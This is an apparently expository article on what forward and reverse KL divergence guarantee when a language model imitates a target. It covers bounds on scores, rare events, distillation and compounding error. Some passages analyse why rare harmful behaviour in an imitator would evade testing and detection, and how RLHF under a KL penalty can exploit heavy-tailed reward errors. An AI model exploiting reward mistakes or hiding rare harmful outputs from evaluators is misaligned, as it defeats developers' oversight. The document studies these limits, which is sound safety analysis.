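If TV is small, the imitator does about as well as the target on any bounded score. Let s(y) be a score between 0 and 1, such as a grader's mark, or 1 for an answer that passes a test and 0 for one that fails. The difference between the two average scores is Σ s(y) [P(y) − Q(y)]. The positive values of P(y) − Q(y) add up to TV and the negative values to −TV, so the difference always lies between −TV and TV.

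If graders approve 80 per cent of the target's answers and the KL is 0.02 nats, they will approve between 70 and 90 per cent of the imitator's. This holds even if the graders are inaccurate or inconsistent, as long as they mark both sets of answers by the same procedure. If they instead give marks from 0 to 100, the two average marks can differ by at most 10.

The same guarantee is much less comforting when the target's failure rate is low. Suppose that the target makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers. With a TV of 0.1, the imitator could make it in up to 10.1 per cent of answers. (There are sharper bounds for single rare events, but they depend on the direction of the divergence.)

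TV can also be read as a rate of disagreement. One can always generate the target's and the imitator's answers together, each with the right probabilities, so that they differ only a fraction TV of the time. In the three-answer example, the imitator could copy the target's answer, except that it gives B one-seventh of the times the target gives A. It would then give A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and would differ from the target in one answer out of ten.

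### Processing the answers

People usually summarize an answer, run it as code or combine it with other material. None of this can increase the divergence, as long as they apply the same procedure whichever system produced the answer. This is the data-processing inequality. As Luccioli (2025) explains it in *Information theory in Lean*, processing data can't make two sources easier to distinguish. The two-outcome step in Pinsker's proof is a special case in which the processing keeps only whether S happened.

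In iterated amplification, the person composes an answer from the copies' replies. If a single reply comes from an imitator whose KL divergence from the target is 0.02 nats, the composed answer diverges by at most 0.02 nats from the one the person would have composed with the target's reply. This holds however complicated the person's reasoning is. With several replies, the divergences add up, so the limit is higher.

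The inequality also means that any difference in the processed answers sets a minimum for the divergence between the originals. Suppose that 30 per cent of a person's answers cite a source, but only 20 per cent of the imitator's do. The KL between these two yes-or-no records is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.028 nats, so the forward KL between the full answers is at least that. The developers can calculate this minimum without knowing the target's entropy if the sample is large enough to estimate both percentages accurately. Even if the percentages match, the answers may differ in other ways.

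### Telling the imitator from the target

Total variation also determines how well anyone can tell the imitator from the target. A test that attributes an answer to one of the two can err by attributing the target's answer to the imitator or the imitator's to the target. For the best possible test, the rates of these two errors add up to exactly 1 − TV, compared with 1 for guessing without reading the answer.

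In the three-answer example, the best test is to guess "target" if the answer is A and "imitator" otherwise. This misclassifies 30 per cent of the target's answers and 60 per cent of the imitator's, so the two error rates sum to 0.9.

A test that sees more answers can do better. For n independent answers the KL is n times as large, so at 0.02 nats per answer Pinsker's inequality limits the TV to √(0.01n). For the test's error rates to sum to 0.1, the TV must be at least 0.9, which requires at least 81 answers. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality raises this minimum to 84.

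The two inequalities give different minimums when a test must be more reliable. Pinsker's inequality can never show that a test needs more than 100 answers here, because its bound reaches 1 at 100. Bretagnolle–Huber shows that the test needs at least 196 answers if its error rates must sum to 0.01, and at least 311 if they must sum to 0.001. Canonne gives the example of telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, where only Bretagnolle–Huber shows that the number of tosses must keep growing as we demand more certainty.

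These are minimums, and the number of answers needed is often higher. The Hellinger affinity gives a better estimate when we can compute it, since an affinity of B for one answer becomes Bⁿ for n independent answers. For the three-answer example with error rates that sum to 0.1, the KL divergence gives a minimum of 62 answers and the affinity gives 119. By a normal approximation, the best test needs roughly 190.

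So a person who reads a few dozen answers to ordinary queries has little chance of reliably detecting an imitator this close. The same is true of expert readers and of automated detectors with unlimited computing power. For the same reason, the developers can't learn much about the imitator's remaining errors from a short trial.

### Rare answers that do great harm

None of these guarantees limits the average of a quantity that can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that the imitator behaves exactly like the target, except that once in 10,000 answers it draws from some other distribution R instead:

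Q(y) = 0.9999 P(y) + 0.0001 R(y).

R is unrestricted, so it could consist entirely of answers that the target would never give. Even then, Q(y) is at least 0.9999 P(y) for every answer y, so the log ratio ln(P/Q) is at most −ln 0.9999, or about 0.0001. The forward KL is an average of these log ratios, so it is also at most about 0.0001 nats.

Suppose each answer from R does a million units of harm and the target's answers do none. The imitator's expected harm per answer is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 units. Raising the harm to ten billion units would raise the expected harm to a million without changing the KL.

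This is consistent with the result on bounded scores. If harm runs from 0 to a million, the average can shift by at most a million times the TV. The TV here is at most 0.0001, so average harm can rise by at most 100. From the KL alone, Pinsker's inequality limits the TV to about 0.0071 and the rise in average harm to about 7,100. These bounds grow in proportion to the worst possible harm, so we have no bound if we can't say how bad the worst outcome is.

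The defect would also be hard to find by testing, like the one-in-10,000 answer discussed earlier. Even if testers recognized every answer from R, they would need a sample of about 23,000 answers for a 90 per cent chance of seeing one. The defect would be no easier to detect from the loss, because the uncertainty about the floor for a single byte of web text is hundreds of times the defect's effect on the loss for a whole answer.

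The example shows what a small KL permits, not what training tends to produce. Ordinary errors may well be mild, and an imitator that is slightly wrong about word choice could have a much larger KL and do no harm. But to argue that the rare answers are harmless, the developers need evidence about those answers, which the size of the KL doesn't provide.

### Heavy-tailed outcomes

In the mixture example, the harmful answers could be ones that the target never gives. A finite reverse KL would rule that out, because reverse KL is infinite if the imitator ever gives an answer to which the target assigns zero probability. But a small reverse KL doesn't limit expected harm either if the target's own outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

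Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, hoping that a model close to the original can't exploit mistakes in the reward. If the original model is the target and the trained model is the imitator, the penalty is on the reverse KL.

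Their first theorem covers any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average. For any number M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has an average above M and a KL divergence of less than ε from the original. The proof raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average, since every score above the threshold is more than t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

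To put numbers on this, suppose that the harm from the target's answers exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. The average harm is then 2. Let the imitator exceed the threshold with probability 100/t and otherwise keep the target's relative probabilities on each side of it:

| Threshold t | Target's probability of exceeding t | Imitator's probability | Rise in average harm | Reverse KL (nats) |
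|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10,000 | about 200 | 0.0017 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10 million | about 200 | 0.0000024 |

The KL falls by a factor of about 700 from the first row to the second, while the extra harm stays the same.

Strictly speaking, a model that limits the length of its answers cannot have heavy-tailed scores, because it has finitely many possible answers and one of them must be the worst. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to large enough values. For the table, the worst case only has to be well above the threshold.

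#### When the tails are light

If the tails are light, a small KL does limit the shift in the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that the shift must go to zero as the KL does. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a rate. If the scores of the target's answers are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the averages differ by at most

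√(2σ² D(Q||P)).

At a reverse KL of 0.02 nats, the square-root bound on the rise in average score is 0.2 standard deviations (0.2σ). The actual rise can be close to the bound. Suppose the imitator draws two answers from the target and keeps the higher-scoring one. With continuous scores, its reverse KL is ln 2 − ½ = 0.193 nats, so its average score can rise by at most 0.62σ. For normally distributed scores, the actual rise is 0.56σ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the gain of a model optimized for reward under a KL penalty. The gain depends on the sum of the forward and reverse KL. When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal for such a model, and its gain equals the square-root bound.

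A similar bound holds for forward KL, but the condition on the tails applies to the imitator's scores instead of the target's. This makes the bound harder to use for certifying an imitator, since the imitator's rare answers are the ones in doubt.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, although Starling's on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of the space, so more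 extreme sequences may exist.

This is decent evidence that those reward models weren't heavy-tailed, but the consequences of an answer may still be. A trading program's advice can lose far more than any reward model's score would reflect. Developers can cap the score to make it bounded, and the guarantee then holds for the capped score. But losses beyond the cap no longer count, which is a problem if those are the losses that matter.

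How far the heavy-tail theorem applies to imitation depends on what else shapes the model. Reinforcement learning optimizes for high reward, which favours finding the rare extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues note that even then, training may produce high-scoring models other than the low-KL ones in their theorem. Pure imitation has no comparable pressure towards extreme outcomes. For an imitator, the theorem limits what we can infer from the KL, but it doesn't establish how likely it is that the harmful tail exists.

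### A small total variation does not imply a small KL

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL guarantees a small TV, but a small TV doesn't guarantee a small KL. Suppose the target gives a certain answer once in a million times and the imitator never gives it, but the two otherwise agree as closely as possible. The TV is one in a million, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 can shift by at most that much. The forward KL, however, is infinite, because the log ratio for that answer is infinite. Sason (2015), in *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, notes that such pairs exist for any positive TV, however small.

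A large KL is poor evidence that an imitator usually behaves differently from its target, because it may come from a few of the target's answers to which the imitator assigns almost no probability. Developers who see a high loss would need to check how it is spread across the answers before concluding that the imitator is bad in general.

A bound in the other direction requires some limit on how badly the imitator underestimates answers. If the target is never more than K times as likely as the imitator to give any answer, one of the inequalities that Sason discusses becomes

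D(P||Q) ≤ TV × ln K / (1 − 1/K).

For K = 1,000 and a TV of 0.01, the forward KL is at most 0.07 nats. Another version uses the imitator's smallest probability for any answer, q:

D(P||Q) ≤ ln(1 + 2 TV²/q).

In the three-answer example, q is 0.1 and the bound is 0.18 nats, while the true value is 0.027. This version of the bound is too loose to be useful for text. A model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 must give some sequence a probability of at most 50,000⁻¹⁰⁰, so with a TV of 0.01 the bound is more than 1,000 nats.

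## Does the direction of the divergence change the guarantee?

Whether the forward or the reverse KL is small hardly matters for common behaviour, but it matters a great deal for rare behaviour. If only the forward KL is small, the imitator can still do things that the target never does. If only the reverse KL is small, it can omit things that the target sometimes does.

### Limits on one behaviour

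Take any event A, such as "the answer contains a threat". The target does A with probability a and the imitator with probability b. The proof of Pinsker's inequality used the KL divergence between the two yes-or-no records,

d(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)],

and then replaced it with the simpler 2(a − b)². That replacement gives away most of the information about rare events, so here we keep d(a, b) itself. With its weights written out, the split of the forward KL from that proof is

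D(P||Q) = d(a, b) + a × (divergence among answers with A) + (1 − a) × (divergence among answers without A).

The last two terms are never negative. Exchanging the roles of P and Q gives the same split for reverse KL, with b in place of a in the weights. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, prove this version for one token against all the others. It follows that

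d(a, b) ≤ D(P||Q) and d(b, a) ≤ D(Q||P).

Neither limit can be improved. An imitator that changes only the rate of A, and otherwise keeps the target's relative probabilities, reaches it exactly.

Suppose the target never does A, so a = 0. Then d(0, b) = −ln(1 − b), and a forward KL of 0.01 nats allows the imitator to do A with any probability b up to 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1 per cent. The reverse quantity d(b, 0) is infinite for every positive b, so a finite reverse KL means the imitator never does A either. The results swap if the imitator is the one that never does A. With a reverse KL of 0.01 nats, it could have dropped any behaviour that makes up less than about 1 per cent of the target's answers, but a finite forward KL means it has not completely dropped any behaviour.

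Solving the two inequalities for other rates gives the range open to the imitator when the divergence is at most 0.01 nats:

| Target's rate | Imitator's rate, forward KL | Imitator's rate, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 to 1.0% | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | almost 0 to 1.0% | 0 to 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 60 million to 1.4% | 0 to 0.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% to 14.8% | 6.0% to 14.5% |

The second row is more realistic when the target is a language model, because softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability. Reverse KL is the stricter of the two here, but it still allows a rate of 0.08 per cent, about 800,000 times the target's. When a is far below b, d(b, a) is roughly b × [ln(b/a) − 1]. The ratio b/a enters only through its logarithm, so a more careful target barely tightens the limit. If the target did A once in 10¹⁸ answers instead of once in 10⁹, the imitator could still do it in 0.03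 per cent of its answers.

To show that the imitator does A at most ten times as often as a target that does it one time in a billion, the developers would need a forward KL below about 7 billionths of a nat, or a reverse KL below about 14 billionths. Nobody is likely to measure a divergence that precisely, so in practice developers can't use either direction to show that a very rare behaviour has stayed very rare.

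A forward KL of D limits how much rarer the imitator can make behaviours whose share is well above D, but gives hardly any protection to those far below it. A behaviour with a 10 per cent share can't fall below about 6.3 per cent, and one with a 1 per cent share can't fall below about 0.16 per cent, but one with a 0.1 per cent share can become some 60,000 times rarer. For a small share a, the largest possible reduction is a factor of about e^(1 + D/a).

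Losing a behaviour can matter as much as adding one. Suppose a doctor tells the patient to go to hospital immediately in one reply out of a thousand. An imitator with a forward KL of 0.01 nats could give that warning only once in 60 million replies.

### Covering and seeking

The two directions are nicknamed for what happens when the imitator can't reproduce the target. Suppose people ask a financial adviser whether to rent or buy a home, and the adviser makes a full case for renting half the time and a full case for buying the other half.

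One imitator always argues for renting, but does it exactly as the adviser would. It is twice as likely as the adviser to give each of those answers, so its reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Its forward KL is infinite, because the adviser sometimes argues for buying and the imitator never does.

Another imitator argues for renting and for buying in the right proportions, but half of its answers recommend both at once, which the adviser would never write. Its forward KL is 0.69 nats and its reverse KL is infinite.

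A developer minimizing forward KL would choose the muddled imitator over the one-sided one, while a developer minimizing reverse KL would choose the one-sided imitator. Forward KL is therefore called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the target's distribution.

The infinities come from probabilities of exactly zero. If the one-sided imitator argues for buying in one of every million answers, its forward KL drops to 6.2 nats and its reverse KL stays at 0.69.

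*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) gives a version of the standard illustration in its appendix, fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. Suppose the peaks are at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best forward KL fit has the same mean and variance as the target, so it is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2. It puts 25 per cent of its probability within one unit of 0, where the target puts 2 per cent.

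Training a language model on text has a similar effect. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the training loss goes to infinity if the model gives any training text zero probability. The model has to spread its probability over everything in the data, and in doing so it also covers texts that nobody has written. It can therefore produce new sentences, including some that no author in the data would have written.

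### Which training methods use which direction

Pretraining on web text minimizes forward KL, and so does fine-tuning on answers that people or other models wrote. In both cases, usually only samples of the target's text are available. As Zucchet and Linderman note, this rules out reverse KL, which requires the target's probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the ideal model is a formula that can score any answer but can't easily produce one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason that reinforcement learning methods minimize reverse KL, and so tend to settle on a single way of solving a problem.

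When the target is a model whose probabilities are available, developers can use either direction. Many now choose on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher scores each token, usually with reverse KL. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 was distilled from more than ten specialist models using reverse KL over the full vocabulary.

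On-policy distillation differs from ordinary fine-tuning in two respects at once: who writes the text, and which way the divergence runs at each token. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, separate the two choices, which gives four objectives:

| Who writes the text | Direction at each token | Closest familiar method | What the target must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
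| Target | Forward | Supervised fine-tuning | Answers |
| Imitator | Forward | DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner's own attempts | Next tokens, or their probabilities, on the imitator's text |
| Target | Reverse | Reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records | Answers and probabilities |
| Imitator | Reverse | On-policy distillation | Probabilities on the imitator's text |

Only in the first and last rows do the per-token terms add up to a KL divergence between whole answers. In the other two, one system writes the text while the other's probabilities weight the comparison at each token. The limits on an event A hold for whole answers only when the sum is a KL divergence. A developer who trains with one of the mixed objectives would therefore have to measure the forward or reverse KL separately to use those limits.

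The way developers estimate reverse KL can make a lost behaviour hard to recover. To save computation, many evaluate only the token that the student sampled. Song and Zheng explain that if the teacher gives that token a lower probability than the student does, the update lowers the token's score and raises the others in proportion to the student's existing probabilities. A token that the teacher gives a high probability, but that the student almost never produces, gets almost none of the increase.

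### When the two directions agree

An imitator that can match its target exactly has the same goal under either direction. The two divergences also agree closely near that goal. Write δ for the log ratio ln(P/Q) of an answer. If δ is small for every answer, expanding Q = P e^(−δ) and using the fact that both sets of probabilities add up to 1 gives

D(P||Q) ≈ D(Q||P) ≈ half the average of δ².

Zucchet and Linderman show that the two directions then also push the model's parameters the same way, if the training text is the same.

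The condition requires the log ratio to be near zero for every answer, and a small average KL does not ensure that. If an imitator gives an answer 1 per cent of the time that its target gives one time in a billion, and is otherwise perfect, its forward KL is 0.01 nats and its reverse KL is 0.15, fifteen times as much. A developer who sees a forward KL of 0.01 therefore can't assume that the reverse KL is about the same. Keeping every log ratio within 0.1 of zero would give a far stronger guarantee than either KL does, because no event, however rare, could then differ in probability by more than about 11 per cent.

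Researchers disagree about whether training gets close enough for the two directions to agree. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that forward and reverse KL reach the same optimum with enough training, and differ mainly in whether they fit the teacher's common or rare tokens first. Luong and colleagues reply that large language models rarely meet the conditions for this, because students are much smaller than their teachers and vocabularies are huge. In their toy experiment, forward and reverse KL reached similar solutions with 1,000 possible tokens, but with 50,000, reverse KL did much better after the same amount of training.

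### Why reverse KL makes a limited student overconfident

When the student can't match the teacher, it can reduce a reverse KL loss without becoming more accurate. In the split above, the reverse KL among the remaining tokens has a weight of 1 − b, which the student can lower by raising b.

Suppose the teacher gives its most likely token probability 0.5, the student gives that token probability b, and the student can't reduce a divergence of 1 nat among the other tokens. The reverse KL is then d(b, 0.5) + (1 − b), where d is the KL divergence between two-outcome distributions. If the student matches the teacher with b = 0.5, the reverse KL is 0.5 nats. Raising b to 0.73 lowers it to 0.38, because the student then samples less often from the tokens it models badly. Forward KL weights the divergence among those tokens by the teacher's probability of 0.5, which the student can't change, so the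 student does best by matching the teacher's probability for the most likely token.

Luong and colleagues saw this in language models. Students trained with reverse KL were more confident than their teacher, with an average confidence of 0.91 in their predictions, compared with 0.75 for students trained with forward KL. The reverse KL students' answers overlapped more with the reference answers, but the share of distinct two-word phrases fell from 0.755 to 0.600. Diversity was almost the same when measured by comparing whole answers with each other.

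Reverse KL also contains a force in the other direction. It can be written as

D(Q||P) = −Σ Q(y) ln P(y) − H(Q).

The first term rewards the imitator for concentrating on answers that the target finds likely, and the second rewards it for keeping its own entropy high. In *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that if the first term has weight λ and the second 1 − λ, the best imitator has probabilities proportional to P raised to the power λ/(1 − λ). With equal weights the power is 1, and the imitator copies the target exactly. With twice as much weight on the first term, the target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) from the three-answer example becomes about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). So reverse KL favours a sharper distribution only when something stops the imitator from matching the target.

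Even then, reverse KL does not always sharpen the student. Zucchet and Linderman trained a single linear layer to reproduce a separate next-token distribution for each of many contexts, and made the task harder by adding contexts or by spreading each distribution over more tokens. Forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher, as their identity for trained models requires. Reverse KL left it with less until the task became too hard, and then the student's entropy jumped above the teacher's. Reverse KL is the student's cross-entropy against the teacher minus the student's own entropy. When the teacher gives tokens nearly equal probability, the cross-entropy is almost constant, so reducing reverse KL mostly means raising the student's entropy. In their experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy.

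### Separating the divergence from who writes the text

On-policy distillation tends to produce students with less varied answers. It changes both who writes the training text and the direction of the divergence, so either change could be responsible. To separate the two, Zucchet and Linderman trained a small student, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on mathematics problems with three larger Qwen3 models as teachers. They tried all four combinations of writer and direction with each teacher, for twelve runs in total.

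Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher, whether or not the student wrote the text. Having the student write the text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of KL direction. The loss of variety in on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL, and using the student's own text slightly offsets it. Each combination had only one run per teacher, but the effect had the same sign throughout.

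Zhao and colleagues had found the same ordering with a similar set-up. In their tests, reverse KL raised the student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 2.45 points compared with forward KL, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. When students trained on answers of up to 4,096 tokens, that chance was lower on average with reverse KL, entropy fell close to zero, and many answers ran on towards the length limit.

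The difference also affected later training. During a round of reinforcement learning, a student distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45 per cent to about 36 on one benchmark, while a student distilled with forward KL on the same kind of text rose from about 40 to about 45. The reverse-KL student had probably lost alternatives that it needed to explore during this training.

This loss of variety is concentrated where the teacher's entropy is high. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, compared a Qwen3-8B teacher with a 1.7B student trained by reverse KL. The teacher had an entropy of at least 1 nat at 18.5 per cent of the tokens it wrote, and the student at 6.8 per cent. Adding a forward KL term where the teacher's entropy was high restored much of the variety. It also raised the share of problems that students solved at least once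 in eight attempts, by 1.4 percentage points for the smallest student and 5.1 for the largest.

Forward KL can fail in the opposite way. *E2-OPSD* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that is given the solution. Under forward KL, the student's entropy rose past the teacher's and stayed there. Their remedy uses forward KL at tokens where the student is more concentrated than the teacher, and reverse KL where the student is more spread out. It improved mathematics scores by up to 4.3 points, but they also changed what the teacher was given, so some of the gain may have come from that change.

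### Exceptions to the slogan

Song and Zheng's survey includes results that don't fit well with the nicknames "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL. In one study of students trained on fixed teacher answers, softening both models' probabilities reversed the ranking of forward and reverse KL. In another, as the number of attempts grew, on-policy students kept or increased their advantage in some comparisons and lost it in others. So a student trained with reverse KL does not always solve a narrower range of problems.

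The effect of direction also depends on what the student has to learn. In synthetic tasks that required looking up facts and combining them, forward KL was better at transferring the facts, whoever wrote the text. Letting the student write the text made correct multi-step solutions more likely under either direction. Forward KL's advantage on facts is roughly what the event limits would suggest, since a fact the student has never stated is a missing behaviour, which reverse KL penalizes only lightly.

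*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, discusses a case where fine-tuning with forward KL may lose more of a model's old abilities than reinforcement learning, which uses reverse KL. Forward KL favours covering the whole target, but the target here is the new data, and a model with limited capacity may take probability from its old behaviour to cover it. Reverse KL can shift a small part of the model's behaviour and leave the rest alone. The limits on lost behaviour apply only to the target and queries that the divergence compares, so a small forward KL on the new data does not guarantee that the model keeps abilities the new data doesn't exercise.

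These experiments mostly measure entropy, accuracy and variety in mathematics. They show what each objective tends to do to a limited student, whereas the event limits hold for any imitator with a given divergence, whatever its training. An imitator trained on forward KL may also have a small reverse KL, and developers who can measure both can use both sets of limits.

### Which direction for which worry

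Developers who worry about added behaviour should want a small reverse KL. If the target is a model, they can estimate the reverse KL by sampling the imitator's answers and averaging the log ratio ln(Q/P). An answer that the target would almost never give also stands out by its large log ratio, even if no reader can see what is wrong with it. But as with forward KL, a sample that misses the rare answers gives too low an estimate.

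If the target is a person, the developers have only the forward divergence, which gives the weaker guarantee about added behaviour. Even if they knew that the forward KL was 0.01 nats, up to 1 per cent of the imitator's answers could be ones the person would never give. At 1 nat, up to 63 per cent could be. The developers would need other evidence about what the imitator does in those answers, such as a direct search for the behaviours that worry them.

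Forward KL is the right measure for lost behaviour, and it works best for behaviours that are common among the target's answers. A rare but important behaviour, like the doctor's urgent warning, needs its own test on queries that call for it, because it makes up too small a share of all answers for a low overall KL to ensure that the imitator has kept it.

The developers must also measure the system that they will run, because many deployed models don't sample from their full distribution. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested their students with a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95 per cent. Applied to a perfect copy, this cut-off adds at most about 0.05 nats of reverse KL at each token, but the forward KL becomes infinite because the copy can no longer give some answers that the target gives. A forward KL computed from the model's full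 probabilities would still be zero.

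## Does a small divergence per word stay small over long answers and many calls?

A small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long answer or many calls to the same imitator.

### The chain rule

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Its probability for the whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the query and the tokens so far. The target's probability splits up in the same way. The log ratio for an answer of T tokens is therefore a sum:

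ln [P(y) / Q(y)] = Σ ln [P(yₜ | y₍<t₎) / Q(yₜ | y₍<t₎)],

where y₍<t₎ is the text before token t. Averaging both sides over the target's answers gives the chain rule. The forward KL between whole answers is the sum over positions of the forward KL between next-token predictions, with each term averaged over beginnings that the target wrote. The rule is exact, and it doesn't require the tokens to be independent.

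| KL per token (nats) | Tokens | KL for the whole answer | Limit on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 0.00001 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A divergence of 0.001 nats per token guarantees almost nothing about a 2,000-token answer. Real models are much further from their targets. Even with the highest assumed floor for web text, the largest Delphi model has an error of 0.113 nats per byte, which adds up to more than 50 nats over a 500-byte paragraph.

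But an imitator can still be good when the bound has become too weak to be useful. Suppose that at each of 2,000 tokens the target picks at random between two equally good wordings, and the imitator picks the first one 52 per cent of the time. The KL is 0.0008 nats per token and 1.6 nats for the answer. The total variation distance is about 0.63, so someone who counted the wordings could tell the two systems apart fairly well, but no reader would be worse off.

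Another imitator might be perfect except in Welsh. If one query in 1,000 is in Welsh, and the log ratio averages 1 nat per token in Welsh answers, the KL for 2,000-token answers is 2 nats averaged over all queries, even though 99.9 per cent of queries get exactly the right distribution of answers.

### Straying from the target's path

Every term in the chain rule is an average over text that the target wrote, but an imitator running on its own has to continue text that it wrote itself, including any mistakes. For example, an imitator that learned to drive by watching a careful driver may never have seen a case where the car had drifted onto the verge.

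Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step when all the earlier steps came from the target. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the imitator may be in an unfamiliar situation and get every remaining step wrong, which adds at most T to the total loss if each step's loss is at most 1. Multiplying the two limits the expected extra loss to T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) prove this quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, it allows an average of 10 extra mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

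Some tasks come fairly close to the limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen whose formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes for the same numbers. A chain of yes-or-no values, each computed from the one before, produces this count, for example, because a single mistake makes every later value wrong until a second mistake cancels it.

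Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train an imitator on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the expert's replies to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate on the situations collected along the way and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

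DAgger outperformed earlier methods at a racing game and Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert available throughout training. For text, the expert would have to continue passages that the imitator began, and developers often skip this step. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the quadratic argument to language models that operate websites, since ordinary training shows them only the situations that the teacher's actions led to.

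### What the log loss already covers

The quadratic bound assumes an error rate per step. A small KL between whole answers is a stronger assumption, because it already accounts for what the imitator does after it makes a mistake. The earlier limit on scores between 0 and 1 therefore holds for the whole answer, however badly the imitator behaves after its first mistake.

The limit is tighter still if the target always gives the same answer to a given query. At 0.02 nats, the imitator then gives a different answer at most 2 per cent of the time, whereas the limit from Pinsker's inequality is 10 per cent.

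Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary imitation can avoid compounding error. Behaviour cloning is the standard name for supervised training on recorded demonstrations. Suppose developers have M candidate imitators and choose the one with the lowest log loss on n demonstrations. If the target is itself one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

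H²(P, Q) ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n,

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between whole demonstrations. For a deterministic target, the imitator's expected total reward then falls short of the target's by at most 4R × H², where R is the largest possible total reward.

Neither formula contains the length T. With 10³⁰⁰ candidates, 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, H² is at most 0.014 and the shortfall is at most 5.6 per cent of R, whether a demonstration has 10 steps or 10,000.

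The proof is based on the first step where the imitator and the target disagree. Both have the same history up to that step, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same along the target's path as along the imitator's. A bound on that chance along one path therefore holds unchanged along the other.

This is consistent with the chain rule. The limit applies to whole demonstrations, so the error per step must shrink as demonstrations get longer. It can shrink because a longer demonstration contains more evidence about a rule the imitator uses at every step.

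#### When the assumptions hold

The first assumption is that the total reward is bounded. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to length, which is still much slower than growth in proportion to T².

The number of candidates must also not grow too fast with length. This is reasonable for a transformer, which uses the same parameters at every position. If the imitator had a separate rule for each step, ln M would grow with T, and DAgger would again have an advantage. With shared parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method that queries the expert during training can do better on every problem. Such a method can still do much better on particular problems, such as a task where the target's first move is very hard to learn but any mistake is easy to correct on the second move.

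Random targets are harder to copy than deterministic ones. A single conflicting action rules out a candidate if the target is deterministic, but noticing that a candidate chooses an action 52 per cent of the time instead of 50 takes thousands of observations. For random targets, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T², and consulting the expert during training doesn't remove this worst case. The number only has to grow in proportion to T if no single action changes the expected total reward by much.

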